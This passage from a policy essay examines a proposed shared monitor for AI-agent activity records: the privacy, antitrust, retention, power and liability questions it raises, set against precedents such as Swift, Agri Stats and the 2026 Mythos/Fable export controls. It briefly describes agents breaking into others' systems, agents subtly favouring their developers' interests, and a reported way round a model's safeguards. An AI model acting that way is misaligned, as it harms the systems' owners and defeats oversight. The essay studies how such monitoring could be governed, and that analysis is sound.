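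A pool of agent telemetry would be harder to defend than TMNL was, because its records would be more revealing and its supporters would have less evidence that it works. The Dutch data protection authority says of the bill to carry out the EU's anti-money-laundering rules that collecting and sharing more sensitive data is justified only if the measures are demonstrably effective and protect privacy well enough (Security Management, *AP kritisch op uitvoering nieuwe anti-witwaswet*). Supporters of a pool for agents can't yet show that it would meet this standard.

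### European privacy law

The regulation on money laundering doesn't apply to AI agents as such, so an operator in Europe would have to rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its most relevant principles are purpose limitation, which requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it for incompatible ones, and data minimisation, which lets it process only the data those purposes require. "Finding harmful agents" might be a specific enough purpose, but an operator would struggle to show that it needed to collect every session.

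The operator would also need a legal basis for handling the data. British regulators considering the technology behind the TriBank pilot thought that "legitimate interest", which requires weighing an organisation's needs against people's rights, was probably the best fit for bulk records with codes in place of names. According to FATF, the regulators still counted these records as personal data because the banks could reverse the codes. In September 2025, however, the EU's highest court ruled that coded data isn't always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling may help an operator that receives only counts or codes, but not one that receives sessions full of names and addresses.

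FATF notes that the law is generally stricter about sharing information before anyone suspects a customer than about sharing it afterwards. Sharing a continuous stream would fall under the stricter rules, and sharing a flagged session under the looser ones. The EU court has been especially wary of collecting everyone's data in advance. In 2014 it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of all their customers' communications. The Dutch authority cited that case against the banks.

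FATF points out that technology doesn't remove the need for a legal basis. Most of the countries it surveyed don't yet use privacy-enhancing methods in their working partnerships, because of cost, a lack of skills and doubts about speed and accuracy. It also found that organisations sometimes share too little because the guidance is unclear. A law specific to agent monitoring could settle what contributors may send, as Singapore's law did for COSMIC.

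### American privacy law

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but its wiretap law could stop a pool. The federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting the contents of an electronic communication unless one party consents, with an exception for providers that need to do so to run or protect their own service. A provider that monitors its own agents can usually rely on its terms of service for consent. An outside operator that received a live copy would be a third party, and the consent would have to cover it too. California and some other states require everyone's consent, which is hard to get when an agent is exchanging messages with a person who has never heard of the operator.

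A related law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts some providers from handing over the stored contents of messages. Its exceptions include consent and emergencies that threaten someone's life. Congress passed it in 1986 with e-mail and remote storage in mind, and it isn't clear how far it covers a conversation with an AI model. An operator would therefore need different legal advice for a live stream and for records that companies upload later.

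The Constitution limits the government more than it limits companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. Under earlier decisions, people generally lost constitutional protection for information they gave to a bank or a phone company. The Supreme Court voted five to four not to extend that rule to these records, because they revealed so much about the suspect's life and he had no real choice about creating them. The government now generally needs a warrant to obtain such records.

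An agent's log may reveal more than a phone's location, so the ruling's reasoning could apply to it too. But people choose to use an agent, at least for now, and the majority called its decision narrow. The ruling wouldn't directly restrict a private operator, but if the government ordered companies to send the operator their records, or could freely search those records, users could argue that the operator was acting for the state. Investors have made a similar constitutional argument against the Consolidated Audit Trail.

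*Whalen v. Roe* (1977) gives more support to a compulsory pool. New York required doctors and pharmacists to send the state a copy of every prescription for certain dangerous drugs, with the patient's name. Patients and doctors objected that a leak could brand people as addicts. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, paying close attention to how the state protected the records. The state kept the forms in a vault and destroyed them after five years, processed the data on a computer with no outside connections, and made it a crime to disclose a patient's identity. Only a few dozen officials had access. The justices left open whether a system with weaker protection would be constitutional.

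The prescriptions were short forms about a narrow class of drugs, so the case doesn't show that a state could collect whole agent sessions. It does suggest that access rules and deletion dates could decide whether a compulsory pool is lawful, and that legislators should write them into the law instead of leaving them to the operator.

### How long to keep the records

The operator could avoid much of the privacy problem by checking records live and keeping nothing. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud providers already offered a service without logs to customers who accepted live checks for abuse, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. But Anthropic searched old records, and an operator that kept none could not do the same.

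Even the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period for high-risk systems might be too short. If Anthropic had kept records for only six months, it would have deleted the record of its January incident before discovering the incident in August. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the period may run out before anyone notices an attack that builds slowly. Chan and colleagues add that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, or after its user has started another to continue the same work.

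A possible compromise is for contributors to keep the full sessions for a year or so while the operator keeps only an index of the time, agent identifier, kind of action and service contacted. The operator would search the index and request a session when it found something suspicious. Human Rights in Finance, a European campaign group, has argued for much the same division in reports of suspicious payments, where a bank's first report would explain the suspicion and contain only what the authorities need to understand it, with wider account history available on request (HRIF.EU, 2026). For agents, this division would require contributors to keep sessions that some now promise to delete, and the index alone would still show which clinics and lawyers a user's agent had contacted.

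### Reuse and breach

People may accept a pool for catching dangerous agents and later find that it is being used for something else. The Dutch authority warned about this "function creep" in the banks' case, and it happened in Singapore. In 2020 the government there said it would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing system, only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already used it in a murder case. After public anger, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

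Many people would want agent records for purposes other than monitoring. Tax inspectors could look for undeclared income, employers for staff who are job-hunting, and AI companies for training data. Some providers promise never to train on customers' data, and pooling the records would undermine that promise unless the operator were bound by it too. The safest rule would list the permitted uses in law and require new legislation to add one. Under that rule, analysts who came across evidence of an unrelated murder would have to ignore it unless the law made an exception. Legislators could let the operator report immediate threats to life and require a court order for everything else.

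Even strict rules about how records may be used won't restrain someone who steals them. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people, which included details of their finances, health and relatives. Pustozerova and colleagues report that experts on AI incidents worry about both leaks from a reporting system and attacks on it. An operator can limit the damage by deleting records early, by storing the codes that identify users separately, as TMNL did, and by encrypting each contributor's records with a different key.

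If someone steals de-identified records, the operator won't know whose they are. It would have to tell the contributors, which would match the codes to their customers and warn them. Under the GDPR, an organisation responsible for personal data normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify the authorities, so the operator and its contributors would have to agree on their duties before sharing any records.

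## Whether the operator would distort competition or hold too much power

Privacy rules protect the people whose agents appear in a pool, but do little for the companies that contribute to it. An operator that kept every user's name secret could still show one AI company how well its rivals were doing. The operator could also become powerful, especially if it could order agents to stop as well as watch them.

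### What the records reveal about rivals

Agent telemetry contains much of what a provider's competitors would want to know. Session counts show how fast the provider is growing and, combined with its published prices, roughly how much it earns. Tool calls show what its customers are building, and failed tasks show where its product is weak. Removing customers' names might not hide who they are, since a session that works through an airline's maintenance schedules probably belongs to an airline. Records of internal tests could reveal a model that a laboratory hasn't announced.

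The companies that use agents also compete with one another. If a dozen hotels sent their logs to the operator, it would hold their bookings and prices. An agent that helps a wholesaler set prices may write down next month's prices before any customer sees them, and future prices are among the most dangerous information for competitors to exchange.

### When sharing information breaks the law

Competitors can break US competition law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Supreme Court has decided case by case which exchanges do so. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), it allowed a trade association to circulate average costs and summaries of past sales, which the association also made public. In *Container Corporation* (1969), it ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who told one another,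 on request, the latest price they had charged a particular customer. In *US Gypsum* (1978), it said that exchanging prices isn't always unlawful, and that judges should consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Exchanges are riskier in industries with few sellers, and only a handful of laboratories run the most capable agents.

An information exchange between competitors can still be unlawful when a third party runs it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from nearly all the large American producers of chicken, pork and turkey. According to the complaint, printed in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), Agri Stats took figures directly from the producers' accounts and audited them. It sent each producer weekly reports comparing its prices with its rivals' for very similar products,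 with the highest price ranked first. Producers allegedly used the reports to find prices they could raise. Executives at two producers testified that they knew of no case in which their company had used the reports to lower a price.

The government's economist estimated that prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent for pork and 13.6 per cent for turkey after producers stopped taking part. Agri Stats argued that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price rises and compared its reports to ordinary benchmarking, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The company settled in May 2026 without a trial or any admission, as Duane Morris' *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement* notes, so the economist's figures were never tested in court.

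The Justice Department considers exchanging information most harmful when it is commercially sensitive, detailed, recent, reliable and available to only one side of the market. A safety monitor also needs detailed, recent and reliable records, so its operator has to prevent that harm by controlling what it sends back rather than by collecting worse data.

EU law works in much the same way. In the leading case, tractor makers with nearly 90 per cent of British sales shared figures on what each had sold, by model and small area, but not on prices. The European Commission banned the exchange in 1992, and the EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998, although the Commission had not shown that prices rose. Sharing monthly session counts for each AI company could raise the same objection.

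*Asnef-Equifax* (2006) is more encouraging for supporters of a pool. It concerned a Spanish register through which lenders shared borrowers' credit records. The EU court held that such registers don't in principle restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the register doesn't identify the lenders, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. The first condition would be hard for a pool of agent records to meet. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission advises companies that pool data to let each participant see only its own records and the combined results, and suggests having an independent party run the pool.

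Regulators treat security information more leniently. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement to reassure companies that competition law need not stop them from sharing information about cyber threats. According to the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*, they reasoned that such information is technical and limited, and very different from prices, output or business plans. The FTC's announcement gives incident reports, indicators and threat signatures as examples. Cooley's *FTC and DOJ* traces the policy to a letter that the Justice Department wrote to an electricity research institute in 2000.

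Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014) stresses that companies still need safeguards to limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information. Sharing incident reports and indicators about agents should usually meet this condition. Sharing a flagged session may not, since it can contain a customer's plans and show how a rival's product works. A continuous stream of data is even further from the kind of sharing the DOJ and FTC had in mind.

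### Blocklists as boycotts

Suppose six large AI and cloud companies agree to refuse all agents from a young company whose agents have appeared in several incident reports. They may have good safety reasons, but they would also be shutting out a competitor. An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is a group boycott, which can break US and EU law.

American courts used to condemn such boycotts almost automatically. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative that had expelled a shop without a hearing. The Supreme Court limited automatic condemnation to cases where the group had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete. A blocklist that every major cloud and payment company followed might well meet that test.

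Competitors can also misuse safety standards. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the main US electrical safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. AI companies could similarly write a standard for safe agents that only their own products met.

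An operator can reduce the risk by sharing facts and letting each company decide for itself, as Singapore's COSMIC requires of banks. It can also list particular agents for a fixed period, with the evidence, and let those listed appeal. But a hotel without time to investigate a warning will usually block the agent, so separate decisions may have much the same effect as an agreement to block it.

### The cost of joining

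Much of the cost of contributing to a pool doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose that keeping logs in the required format, securing the connection and paying lawyers costs $2 million a year. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a provider that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $20 million. If banks and hotels accept only contributors' agents, the small provider can't avoid the cost by staying out.

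Europe's privacy law seems to have favoured large firms in this way, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the GDPR took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors fell by 15 per cent, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent because sites were more likely to keep the biggest ones. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year but persisted among advertising suppliers.

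An operator could limit this effect by supplying free software and charging fees that rise with the number of sessions. Exempting small providers would help them more, but people with bad intentions would then know which providers to use.

### How well the usual remedies work

Information exchanges normally protect competition by combining companies' figures, delaying publication, separating staff and opening membership. US regulators once offered a safe harbour to exchanges that were run by a third party and used data at least three months old from at least five contributors. They withdrew it in 2023 as outdated, according to Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026). The Agri Stats settlement is looser in some respects, since it generally allows data that is 45 days old on average and comes from three contributors, none of which supplies more than 70 per cent.

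Combining figures does little to hide each provider's own figure when there are few contributors. Suppose three providers run 70, 20 and 10 million sessions, and the operator publishes only the total. The second provider can subtract its own 20 million and learn that the other two ran 80 million together. If it assumes the market leader ran all 80 million, it overestimates the leader's sessions by only 14 per cent.

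Agri Stats published much more detail but replaced names with code numbers. According to the complaint, some figures ran to four decimal places, so once Tyson's staff had identified a rival's plant on one page, they could trace it through the other reports. An employee of Butterball, a turkey producer, boasted of identifying the companies in one ranking "with 100% certainty".

A warning about an agent is worthless after 45 days, so the operator could send warnings at once, without commercial details, and delay only the statistics. The right delay depends on the market. The Justice Department points out that data several months old can still be current where companies renew contracts only once or twice a year.

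Agri Stats shared a building and staff with a subsidiary that sold broader price reports. Its employees also advised competing producers. The complaint describes an account manager telling the meat company Cargill how its turkey prices compared with rivals' at particular supermarkets. Formally separating staff therefore isn't enough, and the settlement requires an outside monitor to check compliance. An operator of agent monitoring would be safer if it sold no advice to contributors.

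Opening membership also has limits. Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to grocers and farmers, who could have used them in negotiations. The settlement makes it offer most of those reports to any interested American buyer, and allows the subsidiary's price reports, which were less detailed and already on general sale, to continue. Enforcers evidently think that combined figures and open access together remove much of the harm. But a monitoring operator can't sell everything it knows to anyone, because attackers would buy it too.

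### Seeing, warning and stopping

Competition law wouldn't prevent an honest operator from becoming too powerful. If an operator can only see records, it could spy on people or leak their secrets, but nothing happens to an agent until somebody else acts. If it can also send warnings, the recipients can catch some of its mistakes. In the invented case of the wholesaler's agent, provider A could check a warning by asking the wholesaler whether it had an account with company C. A forgotten password and an attempted break-in may look the same in the logs, but provider A could probably tell which it was from the wholesaler's answer.

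If the operator can order A to stop the agent, A has to obey before it has made that decision. A can dispute the order only afterwards, when the operator holds much of the evidence. The operator would also have reason to stop too many agents, because people would blame it for a break-in but might never hear about the legitimate jobs it interrupted. Contributors would hesitate to criticise it or refuse its requests for more data. And a government that wanted to shut out a particular customer or company would have to pressure only one organisation.

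The best argument for letting the operator stop agents is speed, since A might ignore a warning while its agent copies a file. A power to pause a single session for, say, 24 hours would meet most of this need. The pause would lapse unless a separate body confirmed it. Under this rule, the wholesaler would have waited at most a day for its price comparison. An order to stop every agent that runs on a particular model could affect millions of people, so it should normally need outside approval first.

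### Swift and the US Treasury

A government can use a private body's records for its own purposes, as the United States did with those of Swift, the payment-messaging cooperative. Swift is Belgian and its member banks own it, but in 2001 it kept copies of its messages in the United States as well as the Netherlands. After the attacks of 11 September, the US Treasury began to subpoena large batches of these messages and search them for people with suspected links to terrorism. The banks' customers didn't know. Swift told the central banks that oversee it, but they considered the matter outside their role.

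Swift negotiated some limits. Its representatives could watch the searches and stop them, and an outside firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, audited the programme. Critics doubted the auditor's independence because the firm did a lot of work for the US government. American officials credited the programme with important leads, including one that helped them capture a man behind the 2002 Bali bombing.

The *New York Times* revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission found that Swift had broken data protection law, but it closed the case in 2008 without penalties. Swift opened a data centre in Switzerland to keep messages between European banks out of the United States. The Treasury then needed Europe's agreement to go on receiving them. The European Parliament rejected a first version in February 2010, and a revised one took effect that August.

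Under the agreement, the Treasury must justify each request and keep it as narrow as possible. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks the request before Swift sends any data. The Treasury may search the data only for terrorism cases, must normally delete it within five years, and must accept an EU overseer who can block searches. These are sensible rules, but in 2011 Europol's own data protection supervisors found that the written requests, all of which Europol had approved, were too vague to check properly.

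Swift can also cut banks off, as it did to Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian banks in 2022 under EU sanctions. Many people supported these decisions, but they show that a body everyone depends on becomes useful to governments. An independent operator of agent monitoring would face the same pressure, and private ownership wouldn't protect it from a subpoena. It would be safer if it held few records and if the law set limits before the first request arrived, rather than nine years later, as happened with Swift.

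### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows what can happen when officials order a stop without an established procedure. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

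Officials blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said researchers at Amazon and five other companies had found a way round Fable's safeguards that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

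Anthropic disputes almost all of this. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, already known software flaws. A person close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws.

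Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it refused harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had reviewed the risks with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

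Supporters of state discretion can argue that officials acted within days and got a better safeguard, while opponents can argue that Anthropic could have built the filter without taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Outsiders had little basis for choosing between these arguments. The government published neither the order nor its reasons or legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, which calls the order's breadth unprecedented. An official confirmed only that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

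Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. Anthropic has an interest in this position because it is objecting to an order against itself. However, Hersman, who wants companies and the government to work more closely, also called the government's conduct "seemingly punitive and arbitrary".

Amazon, which reported the flaw, has invested in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, but it also develops competing models. None of these accounts suggests that it did so to hurt a rival. However, an operator would often receive warnings about one company from another with a financial interest in the outcome, so it would need to test a warning before acting on it. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of such flaws with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A scale would leave officials less room for arbitrary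 decisions, but smaller companies may worry that large ones are writing it.

### Ways to divide the power

Dividing the tasks between organisations seems a better way to limit an operator's power than having several operators. The operator could search an index and send warnings, while contributors kept the full sessions, another body held the codes that identify users, and only the deployer could normally stop an agent. Anyone who wanted to misuse the system would then need help from at least two organisations. Having several operators would let contributors leave a bad one, but it would split the evidence again, and operators might compete for contributors by asking fewer awkward questions.

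Mixed boards offer less protection than they appear to. The association in *Allied Tube* was open to people from many fields, and the steel companies took advantage of that by paying for new members to join. A board needs fixed seats for customers, victims and small companies, and members with a direct interest in a decision should not vote on it. SAFE, the proposed industry exchange, has not yet decided who will sit on its governing body.

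Outside auditors can find abuse that a board misses, but only if someone other than the operator chooses them and they can publish their findings. Swift's auditor worked in secret, so its approval could not reassure the public.

Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a power. The US government used a section of the 2001 Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress repeatedly renewed that section. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection when the section came up for renewal in 2015. The deadline gave critics leverage, but only after the public knew about the programme.

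Judges are independent, but they can be slow or hear only one side. The secret US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance refused just 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although it required changes to others before approving them. Public litigation is fairer but takes longer. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a California court found one designation unconstitutional in August and an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September. Half a year is a long time for a company whose product is switched off, so a judge who had to confirm or cancel an emergency stop within a day or two would protect it better than a lawsuit.

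### Registries of agents

A registry would make agents easier for an operator to trace, but whoever runs the registry could also gain the power to stop them. If banks, shops and hotels turn away unregistered agents, removing an agent from the registry stops it almost as effectively as switching it off. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry designs. The table's answers about removal are inferences from how each design works.

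| Design | How a listing works | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Publishers of tools for agents prove who they are and enter a description in a central list | The registry's operator |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | A business manages its agents in a directory that Microsoft provides | The business, or Microsoft |
| A2A Agent Cards | The agent's owner posts a description, often on its own website | The owner; there is no central list |
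| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Many computers store and exchange signed records | Each computer's operator, for its own copy |
| NANDA Index | A short entry points to signed details that others can host | The index's operator, or the company or government behind the entry |

A central registry lets investigators search in one place, but it also makes it easier for a government to apply pressure. Distributed registries are harder to control, but removing a dangerous agent's entry is also harder because copies may survive elsewhere. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes NANDA, a compromise between the two designs, as a quilt of registries in which companies and governments can keep control of their own agents. Credentials would last less than five minutes, so whoever issues them could disable an agent quickly.

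A distributed registry may still depend on a few powerful companies. Many organisations issue the certificates that show a website is genuine, but the makers of the main browsers decide which issuers to trust. In 2017, Google and Mozilla announced that they would stop accepting certificates from Symantec, a major issuer, after repeated errors, and Symantec sold its certificate business. The decision was probably right, but it shows how much power companies that check credentials can have.

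*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the most far-reaching proposal, an independent legal registry that ties each agent to a responsible person or company and can revoke the agent's authority to act. Agents would have to be registered to take part in the economy. The paper lists the registry's governance as an open question, although such a registry could put a company out of business.

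Registering the people responsible for agents may matter more than counting agents, because removing one agent from a registry would do little if its owner had many others. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for agents that attracted more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days of its launch in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled those accounts, or one person for every 90 agents.

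Chan and colleagues worry that compulsory identifiers would push users towards certified deployers, whose agents might collect too much data or work poorly in the user's language. They suggest limiting the requirement to risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. They point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates automatically, as a model for identifiers that people could get without going through a large company. This would lower the cost of entry, but a free automatic certificate would be little evidence that an agent was safe.

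### One country's monitor and other countries' agents

Foreign users would have little say over an American operator. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the Commerce Department's order withdrew it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also restricted foreign AI safety institutes and security staff in allied countries.

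Europe would need more than its own operator to solve this problem. Only AI could read so many records, and a European operator that relied on an American model could have lost its monitor overnight on 12 June. Storing the records in Europe, as Swift did, helps more, though a 2018 US law can require American companies to hand over data they control in other countries. A European operator would therefore need its own machines and a model that no foreign government could withdraw. Open-weight models might be good enough, since Hugging Face used one to analyse a break-in to its own systems.

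An international body could also be the operator. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates the internet's addresses, and the US government gave up its formal supervision of that work in 2016. In late February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's internet domains. ICANN refused in early March, saying its task was to keep the internet working, not to impose sanctions. Swift disconnected Russian banks the same month because EU law required it. ICANN could refuse partly because no government had ordered it to act, so an operator would need a narrow mandate and a treaty that stopped its host country from changing that mandate.

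Such a treaty looks unlikely soon. Chatham House observes that the Trump administration prefers deals with individual countries to global institutions, and that competition between the United States and China makes agreement harder. National operators could at least exchange warnings about particular agents while keeping their records in their own countries.

### The power that AI companies already have

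Supporters of an operator can reply that, without one, a few AI companies keep all this power. A large provider can already see its customers' sessions, warn whomever it chooses and stop any agent it runs. It sets its own rules, and a customer whose account it closes may have no independent body to appeal to. Chan and colleagues add that agents could subtly favour their developers' interests, as large online platforms have favoured their own products. They also worry about cloud companies, because a few dominate the market and watching their customers would mean watching much of society.

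This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks power is not concentrated under the present arrangement. But the companies are separate, so a customer that distrusts one provider can move to another. A single operator would still monitor that customer after the move. If the operator could order stops, the companies would also keep their own powers, so customers would have to worry about both the operator and their provider.

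The reply works better for an operator that can monitor agents and warn people but can't stop the agents. This operator could notice that a provider was hiding incidents, or treating a rival's agents more harshly than its own, and tell the people affected. The companies would still control the agents, but the operator would also know what the agents had done.

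## What makes companies report, and who is liable when monitoring fails

An operator would depend on companies to tell it what went wrong, but a company whose agent has broken into someone else's systems has good reason to keep quiet, since its report could reach a regulator, a prosecutor or the victim's lawyer. American law already protects companies, banks and pilots when they report certain things, though on very different terms.

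### Three legal bargains

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that look for threats on computer networks and share what they find. A safe harbour in banking law protects those who file suspicious activity reports (SARs), and a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waiver protects people who report safety problems to NASA.

| | 2015 Act | Suspicious activity reports | Reports to NASA |
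|---|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | Monitoring networks for security purposes; sharing and receiving indicators and defensive measures | Telling the government about a possible crime | Describing a safety problem, including one's own mistake |
| Protection from what | Lawsuits, competition law and freedom-of-information requests | Lawsuits by the customer or anyone else | Use of the report as evidence, and usually a fine or a suspended licence |
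| Conditions | Written consent to monitor another company's system; security controls; removal of personal details known to be unrelated to the threat | Secrecy; courts disagree about whether the bank must also act in good faith | A report within 10 days, an unintended violation, and no other violation found in the past five years |
| What it excludes | Price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans | Action by the government, including for the bank's own failures | Accidents, crimes and lack of competence |
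| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes | No |

The 2015 Act would help an operator most through its authority to monitor. It lets a private company monitor another company's systems for security purposes with that company's written consent, even if other laws would prohibit it. An operator could therefore monitor a provider's agents with the provider's consent, without asking each user, which would remove much of the difficulty with the Wiretap Act. But the authority covers only threats to computers and data, so it wouldn't extend to monitoring for biased hiring or price collusion.

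The Act gives companies less protection when they pass information on. An indicator includes only what is needed to describe or identify a threat, so the wholesaler's whole session, with its suppliers and prices, wouldn't qualify. When sharing follows the rules, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over it.

Under the U.S. Code, the Act's exemption from competition law doesn't cover exchanges of prices and plans, or boycotts. An operator would want protection for both, because agents' sessions are full of prices and plans, and a shared blocklist might count as a boycott. The Act also leaves contracts in force, so a provider that had promised to delete a customer's sessions probably couldn't use the Act to justify sharing them.

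When a company sends indicators to the government, regulators may not use them to punish its lawful activities. But officials may use them to investigate serious threats and certain crimes listed in the U.S. Code, including violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A laboratory that reported its own agent's break-in might therefore supply evidence for a hacking case against itself. Congress wrote these reporting rules for companies attacked by strangers, and they do not fit well when a company reports on its own software.

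The SAR safe harbour has the same limitation, since a bank mostly reports on its customers. Under it, some courts will dismiss a customer's lawsuit even if the bank acted in bad faith, though a federal appeals court in Atlanta has required a good-faith suspicion. Revealing a report can be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. This secrecy keeps suspects from covering their tracks, but it also means an innocent customer can't correct a mistake.

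Only the aviation waiver is designed for people who report themselves. A pilot who climbs above her assigned altitude and reports it within ten days may still have the violation on her record, but the FAA won't normally fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if the mistake causes an accident. Of the three bargains, this is the best guide for reporting near misses by AI agents.

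### The 2015 Act in December 2026

The 2015 Act was still in force on 7 December 2026 but was due to expire four days later. It had lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November until the end of January, according to McDonald Hopkins' *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that a law signed on 3 February 2026 renewed it retroactively until 30 September. A further law in September extended it to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

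A dispute about free speech is blocking a longer renewal of the Act. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will accept one only with a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He wants to restrain the cybersecurity agency CISA, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Thirty-five business groups wrote to Congress in support of the ten-year renewal.

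Government funding expires on the same day as the Act. Trapnell thought another temporary funding bill was the most likely outcome (*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026), and Congress has used funding laws to extend the Act before. But on 7 December the two chambers still disagreed about whether to pass funding alone or a large package that might include the defence bill (Rosenberg, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, 2026).

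If the Act lapses again, it will still protect what companies did while it was in force. New sharing would not be protected, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* explained during the first lapse. It would still be legal, but companies' lawyers would have to rely on older, less certain rules. An operator that had spent millions of dollars on connections to its contributors would struggle to make plans that depend on a law Congress renews for a few months at a time.

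### Voluntary and compulsory reporting

The 2015 Act made sharing safer but gave companies little reason to share, as the shortage of contributors to the government's indicator service showed. A company that shares nothing can't be sued for sharing, so the Act gives contributors little they wouldn't have by staying silent. The aviation waiver gives pilots something they want when they have the most to hide, which probably helps explain why NASA receives so many reports.

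The comparison with pilots is imperfect, because a pilot has a licence to lose and can write a report in an evening, while a company's report needs approval from managers and lawyers. A waiver that protected only companies wouldn't help an engineer who wanted to report a near miss against a manager's wishes, so it would need to protect employees separately.

Mandatory reporting produces more reports, though not always useful ones. Banks report too much because they fear fines, while doctors, who rarely face penalties, have often reported too little. The number of reports therefore seems to depend at least as much on the penalties as on whether reporting is mandatory.

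Congress could combine the approaches. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) treats the Act and the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents as complementary. The Act supports continual sharing of threat indicators in every direction, which can prevent incidents. The 2022 law requires occasional reports to the government, which help people learn from incidents. The paper also raises the possibility of requiring cloud providers, security firms and other companies that collect a lot of threat information to share it. For agents, such a requirement would fall on a few large companies with the staff to meet it.

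The evidence favours compulsory reports when an agent has entered someone else's systems without permission, since the event is fairly easy to define and the victim may not know about it. Near misses are much harder to define, so if regulators could fine a company for leaving one out, it would probably report every odd session, as banks do with unusual transactions. GovAI wants reports of near misses to be compulsory too, which might work if the law required regular summaries and limited fines to deliberate concealment.

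### Who may be liable for an agent's harm now

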